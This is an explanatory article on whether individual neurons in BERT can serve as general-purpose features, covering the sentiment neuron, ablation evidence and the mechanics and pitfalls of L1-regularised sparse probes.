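# Can a Single Neuron in BERT Serve as a General-Purpose Feature? Evidence from Sparse Probes and Zero-Shot Transfer

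## What is a neuron in BERT, and what would make one a general-purpose feature?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is an encoder, so it converts a passage into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, rather than writing text. Another program then uses those vectors to classify or search the passage. Newer models have long been more capable, but BERT is small and public, and researchers still use it heavily to study how a network represents text.

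Each vector holds several hundred numbers, and researchers often call each number a neuron. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. Some neurons in other networks do, such as the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. If BERT had a similar neuron that behaved the same way in film reviews, product reviews and tweets, a sentiment classifier could compare that neuron's value with a single cut-off, and nobody would have to label new examples for each new subject.

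### One sentence on its way through BERT-base

BERT first splits a sentence such as "The film was a delight." into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It then puts a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token at the end, which makes eight tokens including the full stop. For each token, BERT adds three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which of two possible input passages it belongs to. The sum is a list of 768 numbers.

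Twelve layers then revise these lists in turn. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens in both directions, so that the numbers for "delight" would change if the sentence were "The film was hardly a delight." After it comes a feed-forward block, which treats each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives its operation, in slightly simplified notation, as

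x_new = x + g(x W_in) W_out

Here x is the token's vector of 768 numbers. The matrix W_in expands it to 3,072 numbers, the nonlinear function g transforms each of those separately, and W_out maps the result back to 768 numbers, which the block adds to x. BERT rescales the vector after each addition, a step called layer normalisation. The 768 numbers that leave the layer are the token's hidden state, and each is a hidden-state dimension. The 3,072 numbers that g outputs are feed-forward units.

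In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built this version, which has 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, which has 24 layers, 1,024 hidden-state dimensions and 340 million parameters. They trained both on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The main task was to restore a selected 15% of the tokens, most of which were hidden. A second task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. Neither task involves sentiment labels, so a sentiment neuron in BERT would be a by-product of predicting words.

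A label such as "favourable" belongs to the whole text, so a researcher has to reduce the eight vectors to one. The usual choices are to take the CLS token's vector or to average all the tokens' vectors dimension by dimension, which is called mean pooling. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training, since only the following-passage task shaped it. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the two choices in *Sentence-BERT*. When they scored the similarity of two sentences by the angle between their vectors, mean pooling reached an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements and the CLS vector only 0.29. But when they fitted a logistic regression to the vectors to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative, mean pooling and the CLS vector were almost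 equally accurate, at 84.4% and 84.1%.

Their explanation is relevant to neurons. The angle between two vectors gives every dimension equal weight, whereas a regression can give some dimensions more weight than others. The CLS vector evidently contained the sentiment information, spread unevenly across its dimensions.

The choice of pooling probably matters more for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron takes the value 4 on the word "delight" and zero on everything else. Its average is 0.5 over a text of eight tokens and 0.02 over a review of 200 tokens. A cut-off that suits short texts would miss the long ones, even though the neuron responded to the word in the same way in both.

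### Two meanings of "neuron"

In the literature on BERT, "neuron" can mean either a hidden-state dimension or a feed-forward unit. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi's 2022 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, uses the word for one dimension of any component's output, so a BERT-base layer has 768 neurons at its output. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) follows that usage and counts 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons for the CLS token. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for feed-forward units, of which BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 per token.

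There is a mathematical reason to keep the two apart. Suppose someone rotates every hidden state in a transformer, so that each new coordinate is a blend of all the old ones, and adjusts every weight matrix that takes in or adds to the hidden state to cancel the rotation. The model's output stays the same for every text, although the individual coordinates change. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore say that the residual stream, their name for the running hidden state, has no "privileged basis". On this view, a hidden-state dimension is no more likely to carry a concept than a random direction, or random weighted combination of all the dimensions.

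The same manoeuvre fails for feed-forward units, because g acts on each number separately. The simplest function of this kind keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the units has changed what the network computes. BERT's g is a smoother function with the same property. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose to study feed-forward units for this reason in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They wrote that, quirks of optimisation aside, features in the residual stream should not be expected to line up with single coordinates.

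*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found those quirks in a transformer with 200 million parameters. The researchers measured the kurtosis of its hidden states, a statistic that rises when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then trained new models with fixed rotations between the hidden state and the layers' computations. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values disappeared from the hidden state. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and that Google also used to train BERT.

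Extreme values need not mean anything, however. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for meaning more directly in 12 language models, not including BERT. For each target, such as human ratings of how pleasant a word is, they found the best-correlated hidden-state dimension on one set of texts and measured its correlation on another. Then they rotated the hidden states at random and repeated the search. The original axes did slightly better on average for every kind of target. For the emotional ratings, the average advantage was 0.032 in correlation, and 9 of the 12 models showed it. But the best rotation they could find beat the original axes in all 12 models on every target, and by a wide margin for linguistic features.

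If BERT is similar, its best hidden-state dimension should do better than a random direction but much worse than the best direction. A single dimension that predicts sentiment at all is therefore weak evidence that the axis is special. The natural control is to compare it with random directions, though this matters less for feed-forward units, where the architecture itself favours the axes.

### Frozen models, probes and "zero-shot"

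A frozen model keeps the weights it had after pretraining. The researcher passes texts through it, records the activations and does all further work outside the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples and changes all the weights. Devlin and colleagues report 93.5% for fine-tuned BERT-base on the Stanford sentiment sentences, about nine points above the regression on frozen vectors, although the two evaluations differed in their details. A highly accurate neuron in a fine-tuned model is not very surprising, since fine-tuning may have created it for that label.

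Prompt tuning lies between the two. It places a few trainable vectors in front of the text and adjusts only those, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues measured the activations of feed-forward units at the positions of these vectors. Because the labels used in training have influenced the input, the result doesn't quite describe the model in ordinary use.

Researchers study what a frozen model's activations contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from them. The standard choice is logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. An all-neuron probe can use every neuron in the chosen representation, a k-sparse probe can use at most k of them, and an L1-regularised probe is trained with a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero. A single-neuron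 classifier compares one activation with a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the neuron's average activation over the training texts. They let either side of the threshold predict the positive label, because a neuron whose activation reliably falls for positive texts is as useful as one whose activation rises.

"Zero-shot" here means fitting a classifier on labelled texts from one domain, such as film reviews, and applying it to another, such as product reviews, without using any labels from the second. With chatbots, the term usually means giving an instruction without worked examples.

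### Five tests

A neuron would count as a general-purpose feature for a concept if it predicted the label on its own, and did so almost as accurately as a probe on all neurons. It would also have to stay accurate in a new domain with the same threshold, respond to the same kind of text in every domain, and contribute to the model's own computation. A neuron can have some of these properties without the others.

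Searching thousands of neurons for the one that best predicts a label on its own can turn up a neuron that scores well by chance. If all 9,216 hidden-state dimensions were independent noise, the best of them would still reach about 56% accuracy on 1,000 texts with balanced labels. The chosen neuron's accuracy should therefore be measured on texts that weren't used to select it.

If a probe performs much worse with the single neuron than with all neurons, the other neurons carry information about the label that this one lacks. A small drop does not mean the neuron is unique, since the same information may be readable from many different sets of neurons, a property researchers call redundancy.

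With a fixed threshold, a neuron can fail to transfer even if it still separates the classes in the new domain. For example, a neuron might average 0.8 on favourable film reviews and 0.2 on unfavourable ones, with a threshold of 0.5. If the averages in product reviews are 1.1 and 0.6, the neuron still separates the two kinds of review, but nearly all of them now lie above the threshold, and accuracy drops to around 50%. A few labels from the new domain would be enough to correct the threshold, but zero-shot transfer does not allow them. Measures based only on how a neuron ranks texts would not detect this failure.

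A probe can also stay accurate for the wrong reason, so it matters what activates the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If its training data contain only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general. If the non-politician examples are random words, the neuron might instead respond to people in general. They call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. A polysemantic neuron might track sentiment in film reviews and something else in news reports. Checking for this requires looking at the texts that activate the neuron in each domain, including texts unrelated to the label.

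A probe can pick up information that BERT never uses. Sajjad and colleagues describe the usual way to check for this, called ablation, in which researchers set a neuron to zero or another fixed value and see whether the model's performance changes. Wang and colleagues add random noise to their chosen neurons and, for comparison, to neurons taken in random order. Frozen BERT's own task is to predict hidden words, so editing a stored vector and seeing a probe's answer change tests only the probe. To test BERT, researchers have to make the edit while the model is running, so that later layers or the word predictions can respond.

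### The above-chance share

The loss against all neurons needs a fair unit. On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, suppose that one neuron gets 75% right and the all-neuron probe 90%. Dividing one by the other gives 83%, which makes the neuron look nearly sufficient. But a classifier that always answers "positive" gets 50%, and by the same division it would score 56% while carrying no information. The above-chance share removes what guessing would achieve from both figures:

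above-chance share = (small probe's accuracy − chance) / (all-neuron probe's accuracy − chance)

In the example this is 25/40, or 62.5%, and the constant classifier gets zero.

Blicharz and Grunwald report that a probe on 119 selected neurons reached 76.3% accuracy on a family of text generators absent from its training data, compared with 88.6% for a probe on all neurons. They describe this as retaining 86% of the ceiling, which is the ratio of the two accuracies. If half of the test texts were human-written, chance accuracy would be 50%, and the smaller probe would retain 68% (26.3/38.6) of the full probe's above-chance accuracy.

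The measure depends on choosing a sensible ceiling. A neuron with 75% accuracy has a share of 73% against the 84.4% that Reimers and Gurevych obtained from frozen vectors, but only 57% against the fine-tuned model's 93.5%. The right ceiling for studying what BERT learned in pretraining is the accuracy of a probe trained on the same frozen representation and the same texts. When that probe is barely above chance, the share becomes unstable, because a point or two of sampling error can halve or double it.

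## Where did the idea of one neuron for one concept come from?

The idea comes from neuroscience. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only when a person perceives their grandmother. Textbooks mostly used it as a contrast to the rival view that the brain represents a concept through a pattern of activity across many cells.

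In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) looked for such cells in an artificial network. They trained it on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then tested every neuron as a face detector, trying 20 thresholds for each. The best neuron classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, whereas always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. When they repeated the training without the images in which a standard program had found a face, the best neuron scored only 72.5%, about the same as a simple linear filter. The face neuron therefore depended on having faces in the training data.

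The precedent for text is *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015), a study of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). These networks read a text one character at a time and carried a list of numbers, the cell state, from each character to the next. In networks trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code, the researchers found single cells that tracked the position within a line or switched on inside quotation marks. One cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training could not directly pick up connections longer than 100 characters. But a short program could compute these formal properties, and the researchers showed examples without measuring how accurate the cells were.

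### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a cell that tracked something much closer to meaning. They trained a multiplicative LSTM (mLSTM) with a single layer of 4,096 units only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. This LSTM variant learned faster in their trials. One pass through the 38 billion bytes took a month on four graphics processors.

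An LSTM updates its cell state by the rule

c_new = f × c_old + i × g

where g is a list of candidate values, f sets how much of each old value to keep and i sets how much of each candidate to add. The multiplication works on each number separately, so every cell has its own memory. To represent a review, the researchers took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte and squashed each into the range from −1 to 1. A neuron in this model is one of those values.

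They then trained L1-regularised probes on these values. On the Stanford sentiment sentences, the probe reached 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the work, the team noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, then found that a single one was highly predictive of sentiment. Its values after the model had read IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

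A threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. A probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. Half of those reviews are positive, so chance is 50%, and the neuron's above-chance share is

(92.30 − 50) / (92.88 − 50) = 42.30 / 42.88 ≈ 98.6%

The other 4,095 neurons together added 0.58 points.

The version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference also reports a sentiment neuron in a second model, which differed from the first only in how its weights were parameterised. The second model's best neuron, chosen on validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB. The effect seems to need a lot of text. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis, Denk (2018) trained smaller-scale replications and found no sentiment neuron after 0.2 million reviews, but did find one in a model trained on 20 million.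 In one trial on song lyrics, a single neuron sorted them into happy and sad with 61% accuracy, against 62% for all neurons, but the scores were close only because even all the neurons together held very little information about mood.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text one character at a time. When they held the neuron at 1, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they held it at −1, the model wrote complaints about blank packages and broken products. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences. The researchers suggested that this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a few samples of each kind, without a success rate or a comparison with other neurons. The experiment shows that the neuron influences what the model writes,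 which a probe alone could not show, but it doesn't show how much of the model's handling of sentiment depends on that neuron.

### The plateau on Yelp

The IMDB result involved some change of domain, since the model had learned from product reviews. But the researchers fitted the threshold to labelled IMDB reviews, so this was not zero-shot transfer. Their test on Yelp reviews of businesses also used labels and all 4,096 neurons.

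On Yelp, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using roughly 10,000 times more labelled data added little more than one percentage point, and the final accuracy of 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used counts of short word sequences. Radford and colleagues attributed the plateau partly to domain, because Yelp reviewers care about hospitality, location and atmosphere, and training on product reviews does little to make a model represent these. They also suspected that the model gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review, and noted that any linear probe on fixed features eventually stops improving.

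The model did transfer despite the plateau, since 95.22% is higher than the score on IMDB. The plateau suggests that the general notion of approval carried over almost at once, but that the model lacked finer knowledge specific to businesses. The model did clearly worse than earlier methods on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, which was built from descriptions of images and videos. OpenAI acknowledged that the model struggled more the further the text was from reviews.

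### Deleting the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the released model to test what happens without the sentiment neuron. On each of four datasets, they trained one classifier on all the neurons, one on the sentiment neuron alone, and one on the other 4,095.

| Dataset | All neurons | Sentiment neuron alone | Sentiment neuron deleted | Above-chance share of the neuron alone |
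|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford film-review sentences) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% | 92% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% | 92% |
| CR (customer reviews of products) | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% | not computed: classes unequal |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% | 98% |

The neuron does well everywhere, but best on IMDB. On SST, it makes about 39% more errors than the full set of neurons. Perhaps long IMDB reviews repeat the reviewer's opinion often enough for one running value to capture it, while the single sentences in SST express it only once.

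Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points on any dataset. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 points, which is about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,900. That difference is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's claim that the neuron appears to hinder the classifier there.

They then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each, again on SST. Most of these classifiers scored higher than the sentiment neuron, whose 88.52% fell in the lower tail of the scores. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of containing the sentiment neuron, so nearly all of the classifiers worked without it. This is strong evidence of redundancy, but weaker evidence against the neuron as a compact feature, because each classifier used 100 values instead of one.

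### Sufficient and necessary neurons

Radford and colleagues concluded that a single number represents almost all the information the model retains about sentiment, while Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that a meaningful amount lies outside it. Their results are compatible because the experiments measure different properties. The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying sentiment but hardly necessary. A neuron is sufficient for a classification if a classifier that reads only that neuron does as well as one that reads them all, and necessary if a classifier that reads all the others does worse.

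An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose one neuron identifies the sentiment of a text correctly 92% of the time, and 100 others are each right 60% of the time. If the 100 make errors independently, their majority vote is right more than 97% of the time. Removing the best neuron then does no harm, even though it is far more accurate than any other. Real neurons share many of their errors, so combining them helps less, but the same principle applies. The results conflict only if "almost all the information is in this neuron" means that the information is nowhere else, which the comparison of 92.30% with 92.88% could not establish.

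The deletion test is also limited because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input after the network had already read the text with the neuron in place. An LSTM uses its previous state to compute the next one, so other cells may have picked up their sentiment information from the sentiment neuron. As with BERT, only an edit made while the network is running can test whether the network itself depends on the neuron.

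Even removing a unit to test its importance can mislead. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, how selectively a unit responds to one class poorly predicts how much accuracy falls when that unit is removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that selectivity does help predict how much accuracy falls on particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that when units are redundant, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant even if they matter jointly.

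A neuron that is sufficient for a task can serve as a classifier that needs little compute, even if other neurons could replace it. Those substitutes matter a great deal, though, to someone who wants to explain how a model handles sentiment or to remove a concept from it.

### One added word

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether the end of a text has too much influence. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, and in a separate run added "Terrible". On SST, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final cell values fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and 72.16% with "Terrible". One added word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten added words lowered accuracy to 50.30% and 53.17%.

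They repeated the test with mean pooling. On SST, mean pooling was less accurate before any words were added, at 88.03%, but its accuracy was about 89% with either word added. On IMDB, it still reached 89.73% and 92.68% with ten added words.

These figures are for all the neurons together, so they don't directly measure the sentiment neuron's weakness. That neuron probably has the same weakness, because Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. Pooling also affects how much one neuron stands out. Donnelly and Roegiest found that more neurons had large weights when the values were averaged. So the sentiment neuron seems dominant partly because of where in the text the researchers read it.

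### What does not carry over to BERT

Radford and colleagues left open why sentiment ended up in one neuron, but suggested that the LSTM's update rule might be part of the reason. Because the gates f and i act on each cell separately, rotating the cell state would change what the network computes. The architecture therefore singles out individual cells. BERT's architecture does the same for its feed-forward units, but not for its hidden-state dimensions. Unlike an LSTM cell, though, a feed-forward unit carries no memory from one word to the next.

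The training objective differs too. An mLSTM predicting the next byte cannot look back at the text, so its current state has to hold anything useful from earlier. That includes whether the reviewer is pleased, which affects much of what comes next. BERT predicts masked tokens and can attend to the words on both sides, so it probably has less need to track sentiment in one place.

The training text also differed. Radford and colleagues chose their corpus because it resembled their test data, and sentiment is one of the main ways product reviews vary. They thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. That seems a little pessimistic given the results for BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. A logistic regression on its frozen vectors reached 84.4% on the Stanford sentences. This is still about seven points below the mLSTM's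 91.8%, even though the two models have broadly similar numbers of parameters.

Since the two models differ in architecture, objective and corpus, comparing them cannot show which of these matters most. Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, came closer to separating these factors by training both an mLSTM and a transformer, BERT's type of network, on Amazon reviews. After fine-tuning, the two were almost equally accurate on the Stanford sentences, at 90.4% and 90.9%. The architecture therefore made little difference to how accurately the whole model classified sentiment, but equally accurate models can differ greatly inside, and one may have no sentiment neuron.

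OpenAI believed in 2017 that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. BERT is not trained that way, so the only way to settle whether it has anything similar is to measure single neurons in BERT-type encoders. Researchers have since looked for a direction that represents sentiment in larger language models, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not capture it fully.

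## How does an L1-regularised probe choose neurons?

An L1-regularised probe led to the discovery of the sentiment neuron by giving weight to surprisingly few of the mLSTM's 4,096 neurons. Researchers now use the same kind of probe to look for small sets of neurons in BERT. The probe produces a short list of neurons with non-zero weights, but the way the L1 penalty works is a good reason not to treat that list as the place where the network stores a concept.

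### The objective and the zero rule

Suppose a researcher has n labelled texts and a vector of neuron activations, x_i, for each. The label y_i is +1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

C × Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (w · x_i + b))) + Σ_j |w_j|

The first sum is the logistic loss. A text adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if that probability is 10%. The second sum is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A larger C makes errors count more relative to the size of the weights. *Linear Models*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, gives the same objective divided by a constant, which doesn't change the solution.

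To see why many weights end up at exactly zero, take the best-fitting probe and consider a neuron j with a weight of zero. The gradient g_j is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight moves away from zero:

g_j = Σ_i (p_i − t_i) x_ij

Here p_i is the probability of "favourable" that the probe assigns to text i, and t_i is 1 if the text really is favourable and 0 if not. Moving the weight by a tiny amount ε in the helpful direction reduces the first part of the objective by C × |g_j| × ε. It also adds ε to the penalty. The move pays only if the saving exceeds the cost, so the weight stays at zero as long as

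C × |g_j| ≤ 1

For a neuron with a non-zero weight, a tiny change in the weight changes the loss term and the penalty by equal and opposite amounts, so C × |g_j| = 1. Checking tiny changes is enough because the objective is convex, so a point that no small change can improve is the lowest point overall. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) gives the matching conditions for squared-error regression with an L1 penalty, which statisticians call the lasso.

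For example, if a neuron's gradient is −150 and C = 0.005, the magnitude of their product is 0.75, and the weight stays at zero. With the same gradient and C = 0.01, the magnitude would be 1.5, so the neuron would have to receive some weight.

The gradient multiplies each activation by the error that the probe still makes on that text. A neuron therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it adds information that the other selected neurons lack. A neuron that classifies sentiment well on its own can still get a weight of zero.

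### How C sets the number of neurons

If C is small enough, every weight is zero and the probe gives all texts the same probability. When half the texts are favourable, that probability is 0.5 and the gradient simplifies to

|g_j| = (n / 4) × |mean activation on favourable texts − mean activation on unfavourable texts|

The first neuron to enter the probe is the one with the largest gap between its two class means. It enters when C passes 4 / (n × gap), which is 0.002 for 2,000 texts and a gap of one standard deviation. As C rises further, more neurons usually enter, although one can drop out when a combination of others replaces it.

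The loss is a sum over texts, so doubling the number of texts has about the same effect as doubling C. In Blicharz and Grunwald's tests with texts by GPT-4, the probe kept an average of 29 of BERT's 9,216 hidden-state dimensions whether it had 500 texts at C = 0.02, 1,000 at C = 0.01 or 2,000 at C = 0.005. Readers therefore need to know the number of texts to interpret a reported value of C.

### L2, elastic net and a hard limit

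An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. The square of a tiny weight is much smaller than the weight itself, so moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, and nearly every neuron gets some weight. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. A k-sparse probe doesn't need a penalty to limit the number of neurons, because it allows at most k of them.

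Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give exact formulas for squared-error regression on uncorrelated, standardised inputs. The table applies them to two neurons with unpenalised weights of 3.0 and 0.8, using an L1 strength of 2 and an L2 strength of 1. It also includes a hard limit of one neuron.

| Method | Weight of the stronger neuron | Weight of the weaker neuron |
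|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| L1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Elastic net, before rescaling | 1.0 | 0 |
| At most one neuron | 3.0 | 0 |

The L2 penalty halves both weights. The L1 penalty subtracts 1 from each and stops at zero, which removes the weaker neuron but also shrinks the stronger one's weight. The elastic net shrinks the remaining weight twice, once with each penalty, and Zou and Hastie recommend scaling it back up afterwards. Logistic regression has no such simple formulas, but it follows the same pattern.

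A hard limit on the number of neurons is the most direct way to test how many a concept needs. But there are about 2.2 trillion ways to choose 5 of BERT-base's 768 hidden-state dimensions, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every case. L1 is faster but only approximates the best k neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods on other language models, ranking neurons by L1 weight gave a slightly worse single neuron than ranking them by the gap between class means, but a slightly better set of eight. That fits the zero rule, since a neuron's L1 weight depends on what it adds to the others. Testing neurons one at a time is therefore a better way to find the best single neuron than picking the one with the largest L1 weight.

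### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose two neurons have identical activations on every text. The probe's predictions then depend only on the sum of their weights. If a good fit needs a sum of 4, these are some of the ways to reach it:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |

When neurons have identical activations, the L2 penalty is smallest only when the probe splits the weight equally among them. The L1 penalty is the same for every split, so which of these neurons the probe selects depends on the algorithm used to fit it. Zou and Hastie prove both results for squared-error regression and show that the elastic net, like L2, gives identical neurons equal weights.

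If the first neuron's activations are 10% larger, it can produce the same effect alone with a weight of 3.64. The second neuron alone still needs a weight of 4, and an equal split needs a total of 3.81, so the L1 penalty is smallest when the first neuron gets all the weight. The zero rule gives the same answer, because the second neuron's gradient is about 9% smaller than the first's. When C × |g| is 1 for the first neuron, it is only 0.91 for the second. L2 still splits the weight almost evenly, at 1.99 and 1.81.

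Real neurons are noisy, and two imperfect copies can predict the label better together than either does alone. In the squared-error version, for example, two standardised neurons might have correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the label. As the penalty weakens, the first neuron enters the probe at a penalty strength of 0.60. If the neurons' correlation with each other is 0.90, the second enters at 0.50. If it is 0.99, the second stays out at virtually every penalty strength, although it predicts the label almost as well as the first.

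Exact ties are rare in practice. Tibshirani gives an example with 5 observations and 10 variables in which two algorithms solved the same problem and one kept a variable that the other left out. But he also shows that the solution is unique with probability one when the inputs come from a continuous distribution, including for losses such as the logistic. BERT's activations are close enough to continuous for an L1 probe to have a unique solution on a given set of texts. When two neurons are nearly identical, a slightly different set of texts can still change which one the probe keeps.

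A short list is therefore evidence that a few neurons are enough for the task. The concept may also be stored in other neurons, which the penalty would leave out as duplicates however many there were. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test showed that the sentiment neuron was not the only source of sentiment information, since removing it barely affected the classifier's performance.

### The effect of scale

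A neuron whose activations span twice the range needs half the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so it adds half as much to the L1 penalty. Under the zero rule, doubling a neuron's activations doubles the gradient, so its weight becomes nonzero at half the value of C.

This matters in BERT because a few outlier dimensions have far larger values than the rest. Suppose one hidden-state dimension has a standard deviation of 10, and its class means differ by 0.5 standard deviations. Another has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its class means differ by 1.2 standard deviations. The second separates the classes much better, but its raw gap is only 0.6, compared with 5 for the first. The probe would therefore select the first dimension at about an eighth of the C needed to select the second.

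Standardising each neuron before training, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, solves this problem. The scikit-learn documentation recommends this so that the penalty applies equally to all inputs, and Blicharz and Grunwald did it using means and standard deviations from the training texts alone. Without standardisation, a ranking by weight is also hard to interpret, because a neuron with large activations is easily selected but needs only a small weight, so it ranks low.

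### Checks on a selected set

L1 shrinks the weights it keeps, so the L1 probe's own accuracy tends to understate what the selected neurons can do. Careful studies use the L1 probe only to select neurons, then train a new probe on them without the L1 penalty, as Gurnee and colleagues do after every selection method.

To find out whether the list depends on the texts used, researchers repeat the selection on different splits of the data and compare the results with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index expected by chance depends on how long the lists are relative to the total number of neurons. Two random lists of 60 out of 9,216 neurons share 0.4 neurons on average, for an index of about 0.003. Two random lists of 100 out of 768 share 13, for an index of about 0.07. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used this second figure as a baseline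 in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. In a middle layer of a multilingual BERT, they listed the 100 hidden-state dimensions most sensitive to singular versus plural in Spanish, and did the same for French. The two lists shared 70 dimensions, an index of 0.54.

A high index is easier to reach when the splits overlap, and in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three quarters of their texts. The selection can also be stable when neurons are redundant. In the example above, the probe would select the neuron with 10% larger activations on every split and never select its copy. The index also falls when the lists differ in length, since a list of 60 neurons contained entirely in a list of 600 scores only 0.10.

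Selected neurons should also beat random sets of the same size. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from BERT-base's hidden-state dimensions, with chance at 50%. The 30 dimensions with the largest L1 weights gave an average accuracy of 93%, and 30 random ones gave 81%. With 100 dimensions the figures were 96% and 92%, so an accuracy of 92% at that size is not evidence of a good selection.

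Control tasks test whether the probe has memorised the labels. In Antverg and Belinkov's version, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. BERT cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For sentiment, where labels belong to whole texts, a researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure, including neuron selection. Accuracy on new texts should then fall to chance, and if it does not, information is leaking from the test set.

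The most common leak occurs when researchers select neurons using all the texts and hold some out only for the refit. The test texts have then already influenced which neurons were selected. Standardisation, the choice of C and neuron selection must use only the training texts or a separate validation set, and be finished before anyone looks at the test texts.

### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top k and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and how well the probe uses the neurons it receives. They separated these two factors by giving each of two probes the neurons selected by the other.

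They used the 768 hidden-state dimensions in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, with words from nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as gender and tense. Not every language marks every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They compared three ways of ranking the dimensions:

- Linear ranks them by the size of their weights in a regularised linear probe.
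- Gaussian adds one dimension at a time, each time taking the one that most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- Probeless, their own method, ranks them by the gap between class means and trains no classifier.

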